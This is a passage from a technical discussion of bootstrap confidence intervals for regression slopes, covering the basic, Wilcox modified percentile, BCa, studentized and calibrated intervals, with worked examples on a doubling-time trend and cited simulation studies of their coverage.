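The bootknife does not work for a slope under residual resampling. For a mean, it works because leaving out an observation shifts the average of the rest, and these shifts add the missing variance. In a trend fit, leaving out a residual also shifts the average of the rest, but this raises or lowers all the artificial values equally, which changes only the intercept. The spread of the resampled slopes decreases slightly, by 0.4% at n = 12. Omitting whole points before pairs resampling can widen the distribution, but the correction is designed for a mean, which has one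 estimated coefficient, while a trend line has two.

### The basic interval

The percentile interval has no particular derivation, as Hesterberg notes, and statisticians who look for one usually arrive at a different interval. They start from the idea that the error of a resampled slope, b̂* − b̂, behaves like the error of the real slope, b̂ − β. Suppose that only 2.5% of resampled slopes exceed b̂ by more than 0.6. Then b̂ should exceed β by more than 0.6 in only 2.5% of samples, so the lower end of the interval should be b̂ − 0.6. The upper tail of the bootstrap distribution thus determines the lower end of the interval. If L and U are the ends of the percentile interval, the new interval runs from

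2b̂ − U to 2b̂ − L.

The basic interval, also called the reverse percentile interval, is the percentile interval reflected around the estimate. In Hesterberg's data on repair times for customers of competing phone companies, the mean is 16.5 and the percentile interval is 10.1 to 25.4, so the basic interval is 7.6 to 22.9.

The derivation of the basic interval assumes that the errors have the same distribution whatever the true value, which fails for skewed data. Repair times, for example, have a long right tail. A sample that misses the longest repairs underestimates both the mean and the scatter, so its interval has to extend many standard errors upwards to reach the true mean. With too many long repairs, the standard error is inflated, and the interval doesn't need to extend as many standard errors downwards. A good interval for such data is therefore longer on the right, whereas the basic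 interval is longer on the left.

In Hesterberg's moderately skewed example, the mean of data from a gamma distribution, a correct 90% interval extends 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it. The percentile interval extends 1.43 below and 1.81 above, so it is asymmetric in the right direction, but not by enough. The basic interval, which Hesterberg considers useful for teaching but advises against using in practice, extends 1.81 below and 1.43 above.

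For the slope itself, the two intervals are often the same. If the dates are spaced symmetrically and the analyst resamples residuals, the bootstrap distribution is symmetric, so the intervals match and are equally narrow. They differ when the dates bunch up at one end, or when the analyst bootstraps the doubling time, whose distribution is skewed even if the slope's is not.

### Wilcox's modified percentile interval

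The repairs so far assume that the errors have equal variance. If the variance changes with x, the t interval is unreliable too. Wilcox (2010), in *Fundamentals of Modern Statistical Methods*, warns that the usual t test of a zero slope at the 5% level can then reject a true hypothesis more than half the time. He advises against resampling residuals in this case. He also doubts that testing for equal variances first is safe, because nobody knows when such a test is powerful enough to detect a harmful difference.

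Wilcox's alternative is a widened percentile interval. He sorts the slopes from 599 pairs resamples and, if n is below 40, takes the 7th and 593rd as the ends of the interval. This cuts off about 1.2% at each end instead of 2.5%. For larger samples the positions move inwards in steps: the 8th and 592nd for n from 40 to 79, the 11th and 588th from 80 to 179, and the 14th and 585th from 180 to 249. From 250 points on, he uses the 15th and 584th, which give the ordinary percentile interval. He writes that without the adjustment, the method needs about 250 points to be reasonably accurate in a wide range of situations.

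The adjustment relies on simulations showing that, for a given n, the ordinary percentile interval for a slope has about the same coverage whether or not the data are normal. An interval wide enough for 95% coverage with normal data should then have about 95% coverage with other data. Wilcox calls the adjustment's success somewhat surprising, because a least-squares slope is a weighted mean of the y values and the adjustment fails for an ordinary mean. It probably works for slopes because much of the skewness cancels between early and late points, which doesn't happen in a mean.

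Wilcox tested the method in *Confidence intervals for the slope of a regression line* (1996). He compared four bootstrap methods with a method that doesn't use resampling, which Nanayakkara and Cressie had found to have fairly accurate coverage in simulations with equally spaced x values and normal errors. Wilcox's simulations used random x values, non-normal distributions for both x and the errors, and error variance that was not constant. Only the modified percentile interval had reasonably accurate coverage in every situation he simulated.

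That is better evidence than a large-sample theorem, but the adjustment is crude. It is the same for 10 points as for 39, although the shortfall it corrects is much larger at 10. It is also tied to the 95% level. *R/lsfitci.R*, which implements the method, includes a warning that its coverage has been established in practice only at 95%, and it resets any other level to 95%.

Wilcox's own example shows how little information the endpoints may contain when the sample is very small. He uses five measurements of meridian arcs that the eighteenth-century scientist Roger Boscovich analyzed. The t interval for the slope is 227 to 1,220, and the modified percentile interval is −349 to 1,238. The lower limit of −349 depends on only two of the five measurements, because it is exactly the slope of the line through the second and third points, the only neighboring pair where the values fall. No resample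 can have a lower slope, and a resample has this one only if it contains both of those points and no others. This happens with probability 30/3,125, or just under 1%, and at least seven of the 599 resamples must have been of this kind.

Trends with a few early points have a milder version of this problem. In the twelve-date example from the previous section, 11% of pairs resamples omit both of the first two points. Moving the cutoff from 2.5% to 1.2% makes the interval depend even more on such resamples. Wilcox's simulations drew new x values in every sample, so their coverage is an average over many sets of dates and may not hold for a particular set with an isolated early point.

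### Does the bootstrap avoid distributional assumptions?

A biologist who writes the blog rdoodles tested bootstrap intervals on simulated platelet counts and advised against their general use. Before the test, the biologist had listed not having to assume normal errors among the bootstrap's attractions. People often defend the percentile interval on the same grounds, arguing that calculations based on normal errors therefore don't count against it. None of the five guides for biologists that the blogger checked warned that the intervals are too narrow in small samples.

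The t interval can be poor for skewed data. Even so, Hesterberg finds that for the mean of exponentially distributed data, it is more accurate than the percentile interval until n reaches about 35, although its normality assumption is badly wrong. He calls it backward that many people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones.

The percentile interval is too narrow for two reasons, and neither depends on the errors being normal. The average squared residual underestimates the error variance by the factor (n − 2)/n for any independent errors with equal variance. The second cause is that s, the estimated standard deviation of the errors, varies from sample to sample, which happens with every realistic distribution. Normality determines only the exact allowance for this variation, which is 2.228 instead of 1.96 at n = 12. Errors with long tails make s more variable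 and would require a larger allowance. Using 1.96 assumes that s has no error, which is a stronger assumption than normality.

The percentile interval also replaces the assumption of a normal distribution with the assumption that the sample represents the population fairly. Suppose an AI model succeeds on 90% of tasks of some kind and is tested on ten of them. The probability that it succeeds on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it does, every resample also consists of ten successes, so the percentile interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true value with no sign that anything is wrong. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports erratic coverage, routinely below 95%, for success rates of 80% or more and fewer than 50 observations. Its preferred fix is to add one artificial success and one artificial failure to the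 data before resampling. This works because resamples can then include an outcome that the sample lacked.

Avoiding the assumption of normality helps less for slopes than for means. The percentile interval partly adapts to skewness, but with symmetric dates and residual resampling the bootstrap distribution has no skewness. At n = 12, the interval is then very close to the estimate plus or minus 1.79 standard errors, which an analyst could compute without resampling.

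Unequal variances are a better reason to bootstrap, if the resampling method allows for them. *A practice-oriented guide to statistical inference in linear modeling* (Rajh-Weber, Huber and Arendasy, 2025) compared classical tests, the HC3 and HC4 standard errors and six bootstrap methods in 224 simulated conditions. Percentile intervals from wild resampling were reliable in many conditions, as were HC3 and HC4, but no method performed satisfactorily in all of them. The smallest samples had 25 observations, more than most of the trend fits discussed here have.

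Comparing intervals by length is fair only when they have the same actual coverage. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) compares a bootstrap interval for the mean of normal data with the z interval, the textbook interval for a known σ. At the same nominal level, the bootstrap interval always has the shorter expected length, so anyone who judged by length would prefer it even though the z interval is exact in this case. The paper rejects that conclusion as illogical. In the running example, the percentile interval is 1.00 doublings a year wide and the t interval 1.25, but a t interval with a nominal level of 89.6% would be just as short.

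## The bias-corrected and accelerated interval

Efron published the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval in 1987 to correct the percentile interval for bias and skewness. BCa adjusts the percentiles using the data and usually moves both ends in the same direction, whereas the expanded percentile interval moves them outwards by an amount that depends only on n. BCa does little to correct narrowness, which is the percentile interval's main fault when the estimate is a slope.

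### The bias correction, z₀

Efron had already proposed a simpler bias-corrected interval, which uses one number. If the bootstrap distribution is centered on the original estimate, half of the resampled estimates fall below it. The bias correction expresses the actual share as a normal quantile:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled estimates below the original estimate),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A share of 50% gives z₀ = 0, and a share of 52% gives 0.05.

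Chernick (2008), in *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing*, describes data on 15 law schools with a correlation of 0.776 between two measurements. Under a normal model, 43.1% of resampled correlations fall below 0.776, so z₀, the normal quantile of that proportion, is −0.17. The resampled correlations tend to exceed the original one, which suggests that the original exceeds the true correlation. The interval therefore has to move down twice, once to correct the resamples and once to correct the estimate. The bias-corrected interval does this by adding 2z₀ to the normal quantile at each end. A 90% interval then runs from the 2.3rd to the 90.3rd percentile instead of from the 5th to the 95th. The bias-corrected interval is 0.488 to 0.900, close to the exact interval of 0.496 to 0.898, while the percentile interval is 0.536 to 0.911.

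### Schenker's objection and the acceleration, a

In 1985 Nathaniel Schenker published a case in which this correction was not enough. He simulated 1,600 normal samples at sizes from 20 to 100 and computed 90% intervals for the variance. Both the percentile and the bias-corrected interval had coverage below 90%, according to the review of simulation studies in *Quantifying Uncertainty* (Zrimšek and Štrumbelj, 2024).

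For n = 20, the intervals can be calculated without simulation because the sample variance follows a rescaled chi-square distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. The table gives the endpoints as multiples of the sample variance, for an unlimited number of resamples from the fitted normal distribution.

| 90% interval | Lower end | Upper end | True variance above the upper end | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
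| Percentile | 0.53 | 1.59 | 11% | 88% |
| Bias-corrected | 0.58 | 1.68 | 9% | 89% |
| BCa | 0.63 | 1.88 | 5% | 90% |
| Exact | 0.63 | 1.88 | 5% | 90% |

The bias-corrected interval fails because it treats the standard error as constant. The standard error of a sample variance is proportional to the true variance, so a large true variance can easily produce a much smaller estimate. According to Chernick, Schenker's example led Efron to add the acceleration constant, a, which measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes.

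DiCiccio and Efron illustrate the effect with a = 0.105. The standard 90% interval ends 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. If the true value were at that endpoint, the standard error would be 1.173 times as large, and the estimate would be only 1.40 standard errors away. The interval must therefore extend further up.

In Schenker's example a follows from the chi-square distribution. When the distribution is unknown, the usual method estimates a from the data by leaving out one observation at a time:

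1. Leave out observation i and recompute the estimate, θ̂₍ᵢ₎.
2. Subtract it from the average of all n such estimates to get uᵢ.
3. Calculate a = Σuᵢ³ / [6(Σuᵢ²)^(3/2)].

For a mean, *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) gives uᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/(n − 1), where xᵢ are the data values. The acceleration is then the sample skewness divided by 6√n.

### The adjusted percentiles

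The BCa interval replaces each nominal percentile with

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) ),

where z is −1.96 for the lower end of a 95% interval and 1.96 for the upper end. With z₀ = a = 0, the formula returns the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With a = 0 alone, it gives the older bias-corrected interval.

The formula comes from a model in which some increasing transformation makes the estimate normal. On the transformed scale, let φ be the true value and φ̂ its estimate, with standard deviation σ = 1 + aφ and mean φ − z₀σ. Choose the scale so that the observed φ̂ is 0. The standard normal variable behind the estimate is then z₀ − φ/σ. An endpoint is the value of φ that makes this variable equal to −z, so

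φ = (z₀ + z)(1 + aφ), which gives φ = (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)).

On this scale, the resampled estimates have mean −z₀ and standard deviation 1, so the share below φ is Φ(z₀ + φ). An increasing transformation does not change that share, so the analyst doesn't need to know which transformation it is.

When z₀ = 0.05 and a = 0.03, the 95% interval runs from the 4.0th to the 98.6th percentile of the bootstrap estimates. For the lower end, z₀ + z = 0.05 − 1.96 = −1.91. Dividing by 1 + 0.03 × 1.91 = 1.057 gives −1.807, adding z₀ gives −1.757, and Φ(−1.757) is 4.0%. For the upper end, z₀ + z = 2.01, so the same steps give 2.01/0.940 + 0.05 = 2.189, and Φ(2.189) is 98.6%.

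In the running example, if the bootstrap distribution is roughly normal, the BCa interval is 2.35 to 3.36 doublings a year, compared with 2.30 to 3.30 for the percentile interval. BCa moves both ends up by about 0.05 but widens the interval by less than 1%, whereas the t interval is about 25% wider than the percentile interval.

If the errors are normal and the dates evenly spaced, no shift is needed. If this shift were applied to every sample anyway, the true slope would fall below the interval in 7.0% of samples instead of 5.2%, and above it in 3.7% instead of 5.2%. Total coverage would hardly change, falling from 89.6% to 89.3%.

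Shifts can be much larger for skewed estimates. In the HIV data, DiCiccio and Efron estimated the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, the variance in the direction where the two cell counts vary most. With z₀ = 0.226 and a = 0.105, their 90% interval runs from the 15.7th to the 99.5th percentile of the bootstrap distribution.

### Second-order accuracy

The theoretical argument for BCa is its second-order accuracy. Its one-sided coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while that of the standard interval (the estimate plus or minus a normal quantile times the standard error) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the sample therefore cuts the BCa error to about a quarter and the standard interval's error to about half.

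This advantage applies to each end of the interval separately. The 1/√n error comes from bias and skewness, which make the true value fall beyond one end too often and beyond the other too rarely. *Unusual Properties of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals in Regression Problems* (Hall, 1989) notes that the standard interval's two-sided error also shrinks as 1/n. BCa has no advantage in the rate for total coverage because the errors at the two ends cancel.

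A convergence rate also does not bound the error at a given n. Hall shows that even the ordinary percentile interval for a slope is second-order accurate when the dates are evenly spaced. With normal errors, its coverage is still only 89.6% at n = 12, but it rises to 94.5% at n = 100, as expected from the theory.

The theory also has conditions. Carpenter and Bithell require the estimate's error divided by its standard error to be a smooth function of sample averages and to become normal as n grows. Owen points out that a standard assumption in the proofs excludes data confined to an evenly spaced grid, such as counts. For a slope with fixed dates, Hall assumes independent errors with the same distribution, which must not be purely discrete or have very heavy tails. The dates must stay within a bounded range, and the numbers well before and well after the average date must both grow with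 n, so a fit with one isolated early model is far from the limit the theory describes.

### What BCa does to a slope

Hall worked out z₀ and a for a slope under residual resampling. Let γ be the skewness of the errors and γₓ the skewness of the dates. To leading order,

z₀ = γγₓ / (6√n) and a = −γγₓ / (3√n).

The bias correction and the acceleration are both zero if either the errors or the dates are symmetric. With evenly spaced dates, no correction is needed even when the errors are strongly skewed. The BCa interval is then nearly the same as the percentile interval and, like it, covers too little in small samples.

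At n = 12, one could widen the BCa interval in the same way as the percentile interval, by replacing 1.96 with 2.441 in the formula. With z₀ = a = 0, this reproduces the t interval, so all the extra width comes from the t distribution.

BCa makes a larger correction when both the errors and the dates are skewed. In the twelve-date example with a few early models, the dates have a skewness of γₓ = −1.23. If the errors have a skewness of 1, half that of an exponential distribution, Hall's formulas give z₀ = −0.06 and a = 0.12, and the interval runs from the 4.6th to the 99.2nd percentile.

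Applied to whole points, the delete-one method estimates a quantity close to γγₓ/(6√n), which is −0.06 in this example, half the size of Hall's a and opposite in sign. The delete-one value suits pairs resampling, and Hall's a suits residual resampling. Under pairs resampling, the standard error depends heavily on the residuals of isolated points, which also move the slope, so the two vary together. The pooled standard error used in residual resampling is uncorrelated with the slope.

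It is easy to mix the two methods by mistake because a is the only ingredient of BCa that does not come from the bootstrap distribution, according to the documentation for Efron and Narasimhan's bcaboot software. An analyst who resamples residuals but calculates a from delete-one slopes would get the 0.9th and 95.0th percentiles in this example. The interval would move down when it should move up, and would be less accurate than an uncorrected one.

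For a slope with fixed dates, residual resampling allows a simpler correction that needs no estimate of a. It uses the basic interval, which is the percentile interval reflected around the estimate. Hall proved that the endpoints of this interval differ from those of BCa only by terms that shrink as 1/n². Such close agreement is unusual, because for the mean of skewed data the basic interval is asymmetric in the wrong direction.

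### Estimating a from ten slopes

With pairs resampling, the delete-one estimate is the appropriate one, and it requires no refitting. The slope without point i is

b̂₍ᵢ₎ = b̂ − (xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ / [Sxx(1 − hᵢ)],

where eᵢ is the point's residual and hᵢ its leverage. Since Sxx cancels in the formula for a, it is enough to calculate dᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) for each point and set uᵢ = dᵢ − d̄, where d̄ is the average of the dᵢ.

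At n = 10, the measure of skewness is therefore computed from ten numbers. Even for the mean of ten normal values, where the correct a is zero, the estimated a has a standard deviation of about 0.03, the same size as the acceleration in the worked example. The estimate probably varies more for a slope, because the factor xᵢ − x̄ gives the earliest and latest points most of the influence.

Cubing increases that influence further. In the twelve-date example, if every residual has its typical size, the first point contributes 59% of the sum of dᵢ² and 78% of the sum of |dᵢ|³. The sign of a then depends largely on whether the first model falls above or below the line, and one residual is very weak evidence about the skewness of the errors. If the model falls below the line, a tends to be positive and BCa moves the interval towards faster growth; if above, towards slower growth.

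The estimate also has a maximum size. Because the uᵢ add up to zero, a is largest when one of them equals n − 1 and all the others equal −1, or any multiple of this pattern. The sum of squares is then n(n − 1) and the sum of cubes n(n − 1)(n − 2), so

|a| ≤ (n − 2) / (6√(n(n − 1))).

The estimated acceleration cannot exceed 0.14 in magnitude at n = 10 or 0.15 at n = 20, and this limit approaches 1/6 as n grows. The estimate reaches the limit only when a single point accounts for all the asymmetry.

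Even an acceleration this large would not make the interval wide enough. With z₀ = 0 and a = 0.14, a 95% interval at n = 10 runs from the 6.2nd to the 99.7th percentile of the bootstrap distribution. If that distribution is roughly normal, the interval is 8% wider than the percentile interval, while the t interval is 32% wider than the percentile interval.

### The usual recommendation and the doubts about it

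Zrimšek and Štrumbelj nevertheless find that BCa is the most common recommendation in the literature, and that this recommendation rests mostly on theoretical results. Puth, Neuhäuser and Ruxton (2015), writing for ecologists in *On the variety of methods for calculating confidence intervals by bootstrapping*, recommend BCa for its generally good performance. They also warn that bootstrap intervals typically have coverage below the nominal level, and that any method can be unreliable in small samples.

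Adding the acceleration resolved Schenker's objection for the case in the table above, where the analyst knows that the data are normal and can calculate *a* from that model. In 2009 Chernick and LaBudde tested intervals for a variance again, using samples of 10 to 3,600 observations from normal, log-normal, gamma, t and uniform distributions. They compared the percentile, bias-corrected and BCa intervals with ABC, an approximation to BCa that needs no resampling. According to Zrimšek and Štrumbelj's summary, the second-order accurate methods could converge slowly and do worse than the percentile interval.

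The acceleration *a* is especially hard to estimate for a variance, because the effect of leaving out one observation depends on its squared distance from the mean. The formula for *a* cubes these effects, so it involves sixth powers of the data, and one outlying value can dominate the result. For a slope, the formula involves only third powers of the residuals, so *a* should be less erratic unless one point has high leverage. The slow convergence that Chernick and LaBudde found may therefore be less of a problem for an evenly spaced trend.

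Studies of other estimates also found that BCa performs poorly in small samples. Owen found coverage far below nominal for many means with n between 2 and 20. In Zrimšek and Štrumbelj's simulations, BCa did relatively poorly in small samples, but from n = 64 its coverage was second best, behind the double bootstrap, which also resamples each resample.

DiCiccio and Efron caution that the small-sample gains have been less striking when the analyst assumes no distribution. One example is their correlation between the cell counts of 20 patients. With resamples from a fitted normal distribution, the 90% BCa interval is 0.47 to 0.86, the same as the exact interval under that model. With resamples of the patients themselves, it is 0.55 to 0.85, about a quarter shorter. The shorter interval is not necessarily wrong, because the data may not be normal, but much of the first interval's accuracy came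 from the assumed model.

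## Studentized and calibrated intervals

BCa intervals are too narrow because they don't account for the uncertainty in the standard error. The studentized, or bootstrap-t, interval accounts for it by resampling T, the error in the slope divided by the slope's standard error, rather than the slope alone. It estimates the distribution of T from the data instead of taking it from a printed table, as the textbook t interval does.

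For a trend line, the steps are:

1. Fit the line and record its slope b̂ and standard error SE.
2. Draw a resample, fit a line to it, and record the new slope b̂* and its standard error SE*, calculated from the resample's own residuals.
3. Compute t* = (b̂* − b̂)/SE*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*, called q₁ and q₂.
5. Report the interval from b̂ − q₂·SE to b̂ − q₁·SE.

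The quantiles swap places in the last step. If T lies between q₁ and q₂ in 95% of samples, then

q₁ < (b̂ − β)/SE < q₂, which is the same as b̂ − q₂·SE < β < b̂ − q₁·SE.

A large positive T means the estimate is too high, so the upper quantile sets the interval's lower limit. Suppose the quantiles are −2.6 and 2.0 in the running example, where the slope is 2.8 and the standard error is 0.28. The interval then runs from 2.8 − 2.0 × 0.28 = 2.24 to 2.8 + 2.6 × 0.28 = 3.53 doublings a year.

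### Why the interval is wide enough

Dividing by SE* corrects for both causes of the percentile interval's narrowness. One cause is that the residuals are smaller than the true errors. Under residual resampling, this shrinks the spread of b̂*, but it shrinks SE* in the same proportion, so t* is unaffected. The analyst can divide the sum of squared residuals by either n or n − 2, provided SE and SE* use the same divisor.

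The other cause is that the standard error varies from sample to sample, and SE* varies between resamples in much the same way. Some resamples contain mostly small residuals, which makes SE* small and t* large. These resamples lengthen the tails of t*, as in the t distribution.

With twelve points and residuals that look roughly normal, the quantiles of t* should be near ±2.2, and the studentized interval should be near the t interval of 2.18 to 3.42. Hesterberg found in simulations that, for means of normal data, the studentized interval does extremely well even in very small samples. This agrees with the large-sample formulas that Owen lists for a mean, where the coverage errors of the percentile and BCa intervals include a negative term that remains even when the data are normal, while the coverage error of the studentized interval has no such term.

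For means, studentizing also corrects for skewness. When the data have a long right tail, the standard error tends to rise with the average, so T is skewed left, twice as strongly as the average is skewed right. In Hesterberg's 1,664 repair times, the studentized interval extends 0.646 below the mean and 0.762 above it, compared with 0.683 and 0.718 for the percentile interval. For exponentially distributed data, he estimates that the studentized interval needs 101 observations to bring both one-sided miss rates within 10% of their target, while the percentile interval needs 2,383.

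A slope benefits less from this. Hall showed that, under residual resampling, dividing the slope's error by its standard error leaves its skewness unchanged to leading order. If the dates are also symmetric around their average, t* is exactly symmetric, as are the resampled slopes. A slope therefore gains mainly from the extra width.

### Hall's result for slopes

In most problems, the coverage error of a studentized interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, both at each end and in total. Hall proved in 1989 that it shrinks faster for a regression slope, as n^(−3/2) at each end and as n^(−2) in total. The coverage error of a BCa interval for a slope still shrinks as 1/n in both cases.

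According to *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026), an interval normally has to be symmetric around the estimate to reach a coverage error of order n^(−2), with a half-width equal to SE times the 95th percentile of |t*|. A symmetric interval can't adjust for skewness. Hall's interval reaches the same order while cutting off 2.5% at each end separately.

His proof requires fixed dates, residual resampling, and independent, identically distributed errors. Slopes are special because of the step involving the skewness of these errors, which affects the studentized endpoints and which the bootstrap has to estimate from the residuals. The skewness estimate could cause a coverage error of order 1/n, but only if its error is correlated with the error in the slope estimate.

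To see why it isn't, let δᵢ = εᵢ/σ be the standardized error of point i. The standardized mistake in the slope is

S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)δᵢ / √Sxx.

The formula for skewness makes no use of the dates, so it treats all points alike. To leading order, the mistake in the estimated skewness is proportional to

U = Σu(δᵢ) / √n,

where u is the same function for every point. Since the errors are independent with mean zero, only products from the same point contribute to the average of S·U:

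E(S·U) = E[δ·u(δ)] · Σ(xᵢ − x̄) / √(n·Sxx) = 0.

The sum is zero because deviations from an average always add up to zero. This removes the 1/n error at each end. The remaining errors of order n^(−3/2) have opposite effects at the two ends, so they cancel in the total.

The argument fails if the error distribution changes over time, because the factor E[δ·u(δ)] then differs between dates and cannot be taken outside the sum. Hall also found that the advantage generally disappears under pairs resampling when the errors may depend on x, and the total error returns to order 1/n. The same happens for the height of the line at a given date, because the weights on the errors do not sum to zero. A forecast of the trend's level in 2028, for instance, does not benefit, even though it uses the same slope.

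### What the order says about ten points

An error of order n^(−2) is roughly C/n² for large n, where C is a constant. As with BCa, the theorem does not specify C, so it does not bound the error at a given n. The constant depends on the spacing of the dates and the shape of the error distribution, including how heavy its tails are. At n = 10, C = 1 gives an error of one percentage point, and C = 5 gives five points.

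At n = 12 with normal errors, the percentile interval's coverage for a slope is 5.4 percentage points too low. If the studentized interval's coverage error were C/n² at that sample size, C would have to be nearly 8 for the error to be as large. The studentized interval is therefore likely to do better when the errors are well behaved, but C/n² may be a poor approximation with so few data points. For the mean of lognormal data, which are extremely skewed, Owen found that such formulas predicted an impossible negative coverage.

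Methods whose coverage errors have the same order can also perform very differently in small samples. For a mean, the BCa and studentized intervals both have coverage errors of order 1/n. Owen compared them on 10,000 samples of ten exponentially distributed values, with a target of 95%. The studentized interval had 94.2% coverage and BCa had 87.7%. The t interval had 90.0%, more than BCa, even though its coverage error at each end shrinks more slowly as n grows.

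*Calibrating Confidence Coefficients* (Loh, 1987) also tested intervals for the mean of ten observations. The table shows their actual coverage at a 90% target, with simulation errors of up to two percentage points.

| Distribution of the data | t interval | Percentile interval | Studentized interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89% | 83% | 90% |
| Uniform | 89% | 86% | 93% |
| Mixture of two normals | 89% | 76% | 76% |
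| Exponential | 86% | 79% | 87% |

The mixture combines a narrow and a wide normal distribution with different centers. Loh chose it because it is known to be difficult for the t test, yet the t interval had almost correct coverage, while the studentized interval missed the mean in nearly a quarter of samples. Ten values may be too few for the bootstrap to improve on the t table with such a distribution. Loh used only 100 resamples per interval, which adds Monte Carlo error, but this seems unlikely to explain a coverage shortfall of 14 percentage points.

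### When the resampled standard error is tiny

The studentized interval can also be far too long. In Owen's exponential samples, its average length was 1.87, compared with 1.33 for the t interval and 1.17 for BCa. He traces this to resamples that leave out the extreme observations. These resamples have a small standard deviation, so an ordinary difference between the resampled mean and the original mean produces a very large t*.

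Trend fits have the same problem under pairs resampling. On average, a resample of ten points contains 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 6.5 distinct points. About 15% of resamples have five or fewer, and nearly 2% have four or fewer. A line can pass close to a few points even when the original data are widely scattered. The formula for s² still divides by n − 2 = 8, as if there were ten distinct points, so SE* is too small.

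A resample may consist of five of the ten points, each drawn twice, with dates as spread out as the original ones. This leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. With normal errors, t* exceeds 3.67 in 2.5% of such cases, whereas a t variable with 8 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.31 equally often. About one resample in 1,500 has only three distinct points, and if these nearly form a straight line, t* can be in the hundreds. About five resamples in a million have two distinct points, which makes SE* zero and t* infinite.

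Studentizing helps with one weakness of pairs resampling. When a resample omits an isolated early model, its slope becomes less precise, but SE* also increases, so dividing by SE* reduces that resample's influence on the interval's endpoints. Problems arise when SE* is small by chance.

Residual resampling is more stable. It also draws some residuals more than once, but it assigns the copies to different dates, so the fitted line cannot pass through all of them. Each resample keeps all n distinct dates, and the divisor n − 2 remains appropriate.

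The instability can be much worse for other estimates. Loh computed 90% studentized intervals for a variance from 20 exponentially distributed values. The true variance was 1, and the intervals averaged about 55 in length, yet only 83% of them contained the true value. McCarthy and colleagues saw erratic results for regression slopes when they estimated the standard error by a further layer of resampling. They also quote Hall's 1988 warning that his reasons for preferring the studentized interval are much weaker without a stable variance estimate.

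Owen avoids this by giving every observation a random positive weight instead of drawing it a whole number of times. He draws the weights from a beta distribution and multiplies them by four, so that their mean, variance and skewness are all 1. Many weights are close to zero but none is exactly zero, so the standard error cannot be zero unless all the observations are equal. In the exponential samples, this reduced the average interval length from 1.87 to 1.52, with coverage of 93.1%. Owen tested the method only on means. In a trend fit, the weights would at least keep every date in every resample.

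### Choosing the standard error

The accuracy of a studentized interval depends on its standard error. In the earlier twelve-date example, doubling the noise in the first measurement made the textbook standard error 31% too low, so the real T is about 1.4 times as spread out as it would be with a correct standard error. Residual resampling misses this extra spread because it pools the residuals from all dates. The quantiles of t* remain near ±2.2, and the interval is too short.

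An analyst who suspects unequal variances should use wild or pairs resampling and compute both SE and SE* with the same robust formula, such as HC2 or HC3. This makes the distribution of T less dependent on the unknown variances, although a robust standard error is itself unstable when it depends mainly on one or two early points.

Sometimes no formula for SE* is available. For example, if an analyst resamples the test tasks behind each model's time horizon as well as the models, the textbook formula no longer covers all the uncertainty. The analyst can instead estimate SE* by resampling each resample, but 10,000 resamples with 1,000 inner resamples each require ten million fits. He and colleagues show that three to five inner resamples can be enough. A standard error based on so few resamples varies a lot, but if the analyst calculates the original SE from equally few, the quantiles of t*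 account for that variation. The resulting interval is somewhat longer, and the method still needs many outer resamples.

### Calibration

Calibration changes an interval's nominal level but keeps its form. If a nominal 95% interval has only 90% coverage, a wider interval of the same type, with a nominal level of perhaps 98%, may have the desired 95% coverage.

The actual coverage is unknown because the true distribution is unknown. Loh proposed estimating it by simulating many samples from a distribution fitted to the data, calculating an interval from each, and counting how many intervals contain the fitted distribution's true value, which is known.

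The estimates were reasonably good even at n = 10. For the percentile interval of a normal mean, the average estimate was 84% and the actual coverage was 83%. The average estimate was too high for difficult data. It was 81% for the mixture, where the actual coverage was 76%, and 82% for exponential data, where the actual coverage was 79%.

To correct the nominal level, Loh used a linear interpolation. Suppose that a 90% interval has an estimated coverage of 70%. An interval with a nominal level of 100% would always contain the true value, so the line between these two cases reaches 90% coverage at a nominal level of

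0.90 + 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 96.67%.

For exponential data at n = 20, this correction raised the coverage of the textbook interval for a variance only from 64% to 69%, against a target of 90%. The fitted distribution cannot contain much information about a long tail when the sample has few values from it.

For a slope, calibration gives the expanded percentile interval when the analyst resamples residuals that look roughly normal. In the simulation, the fitted slope b̂ is the true value, and at n = 12 a 95% percentile interval contains it about 89.6% of the time. Raising the simulated coverage to 95% requires the 0.73rd and 99.27th percentiles, the same ones that Hesterberg's formula gives. Calibration finds them from the data instead of a t table, so it can also adjust for residuals that are not normal. Linear interpolation would give a nominal level of 97.6% instead of the necessary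 98.5%, and the resulting interval would have about 93.4% coverage.

### The calibrated percentile interval for regression slopes

McCarthy and colleagues developed a calibrated percentile interval for slopes when x is random and the true relationship may be curved. It uses a double bootstrap:

1. Draw 2,000 pairs resamples from the data and compute their slopes.
2. Draw 2,000 further resamples from each of these and compute their slopes too.
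3. Find the percentiles, equally far from both ends, between which the original slope b̂ lies in 90% of the 2,000 second-level distributions. (For a 95% interval, the share is 95%.)
4. Take the same percentiles of the first-level slopes as the interval.

One interval requires four million second-level fits, which is manageable for a straight line. McCarthy and colleagues proved that the interval's total coverage error is of order n^(−2), even when resampling pairs and without assuming a straight trend. Under these conditions, the error of Hall's studentized interval is larger, generally of order n^(−1).

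The method was tested in 48 simulated scenarios with 32, 64, 128 or 256 points. The true relationship was linear, exponential or cubic. The x values were normal or lognormal, and the noise was normal, lognormal or proportional to the size of x. Each scenario had 500 simulated data sets and a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Calibrated percentile interval | 3.8 points |
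| Best robust standard error | 5.8 points |
| BCa | 8.9 points |

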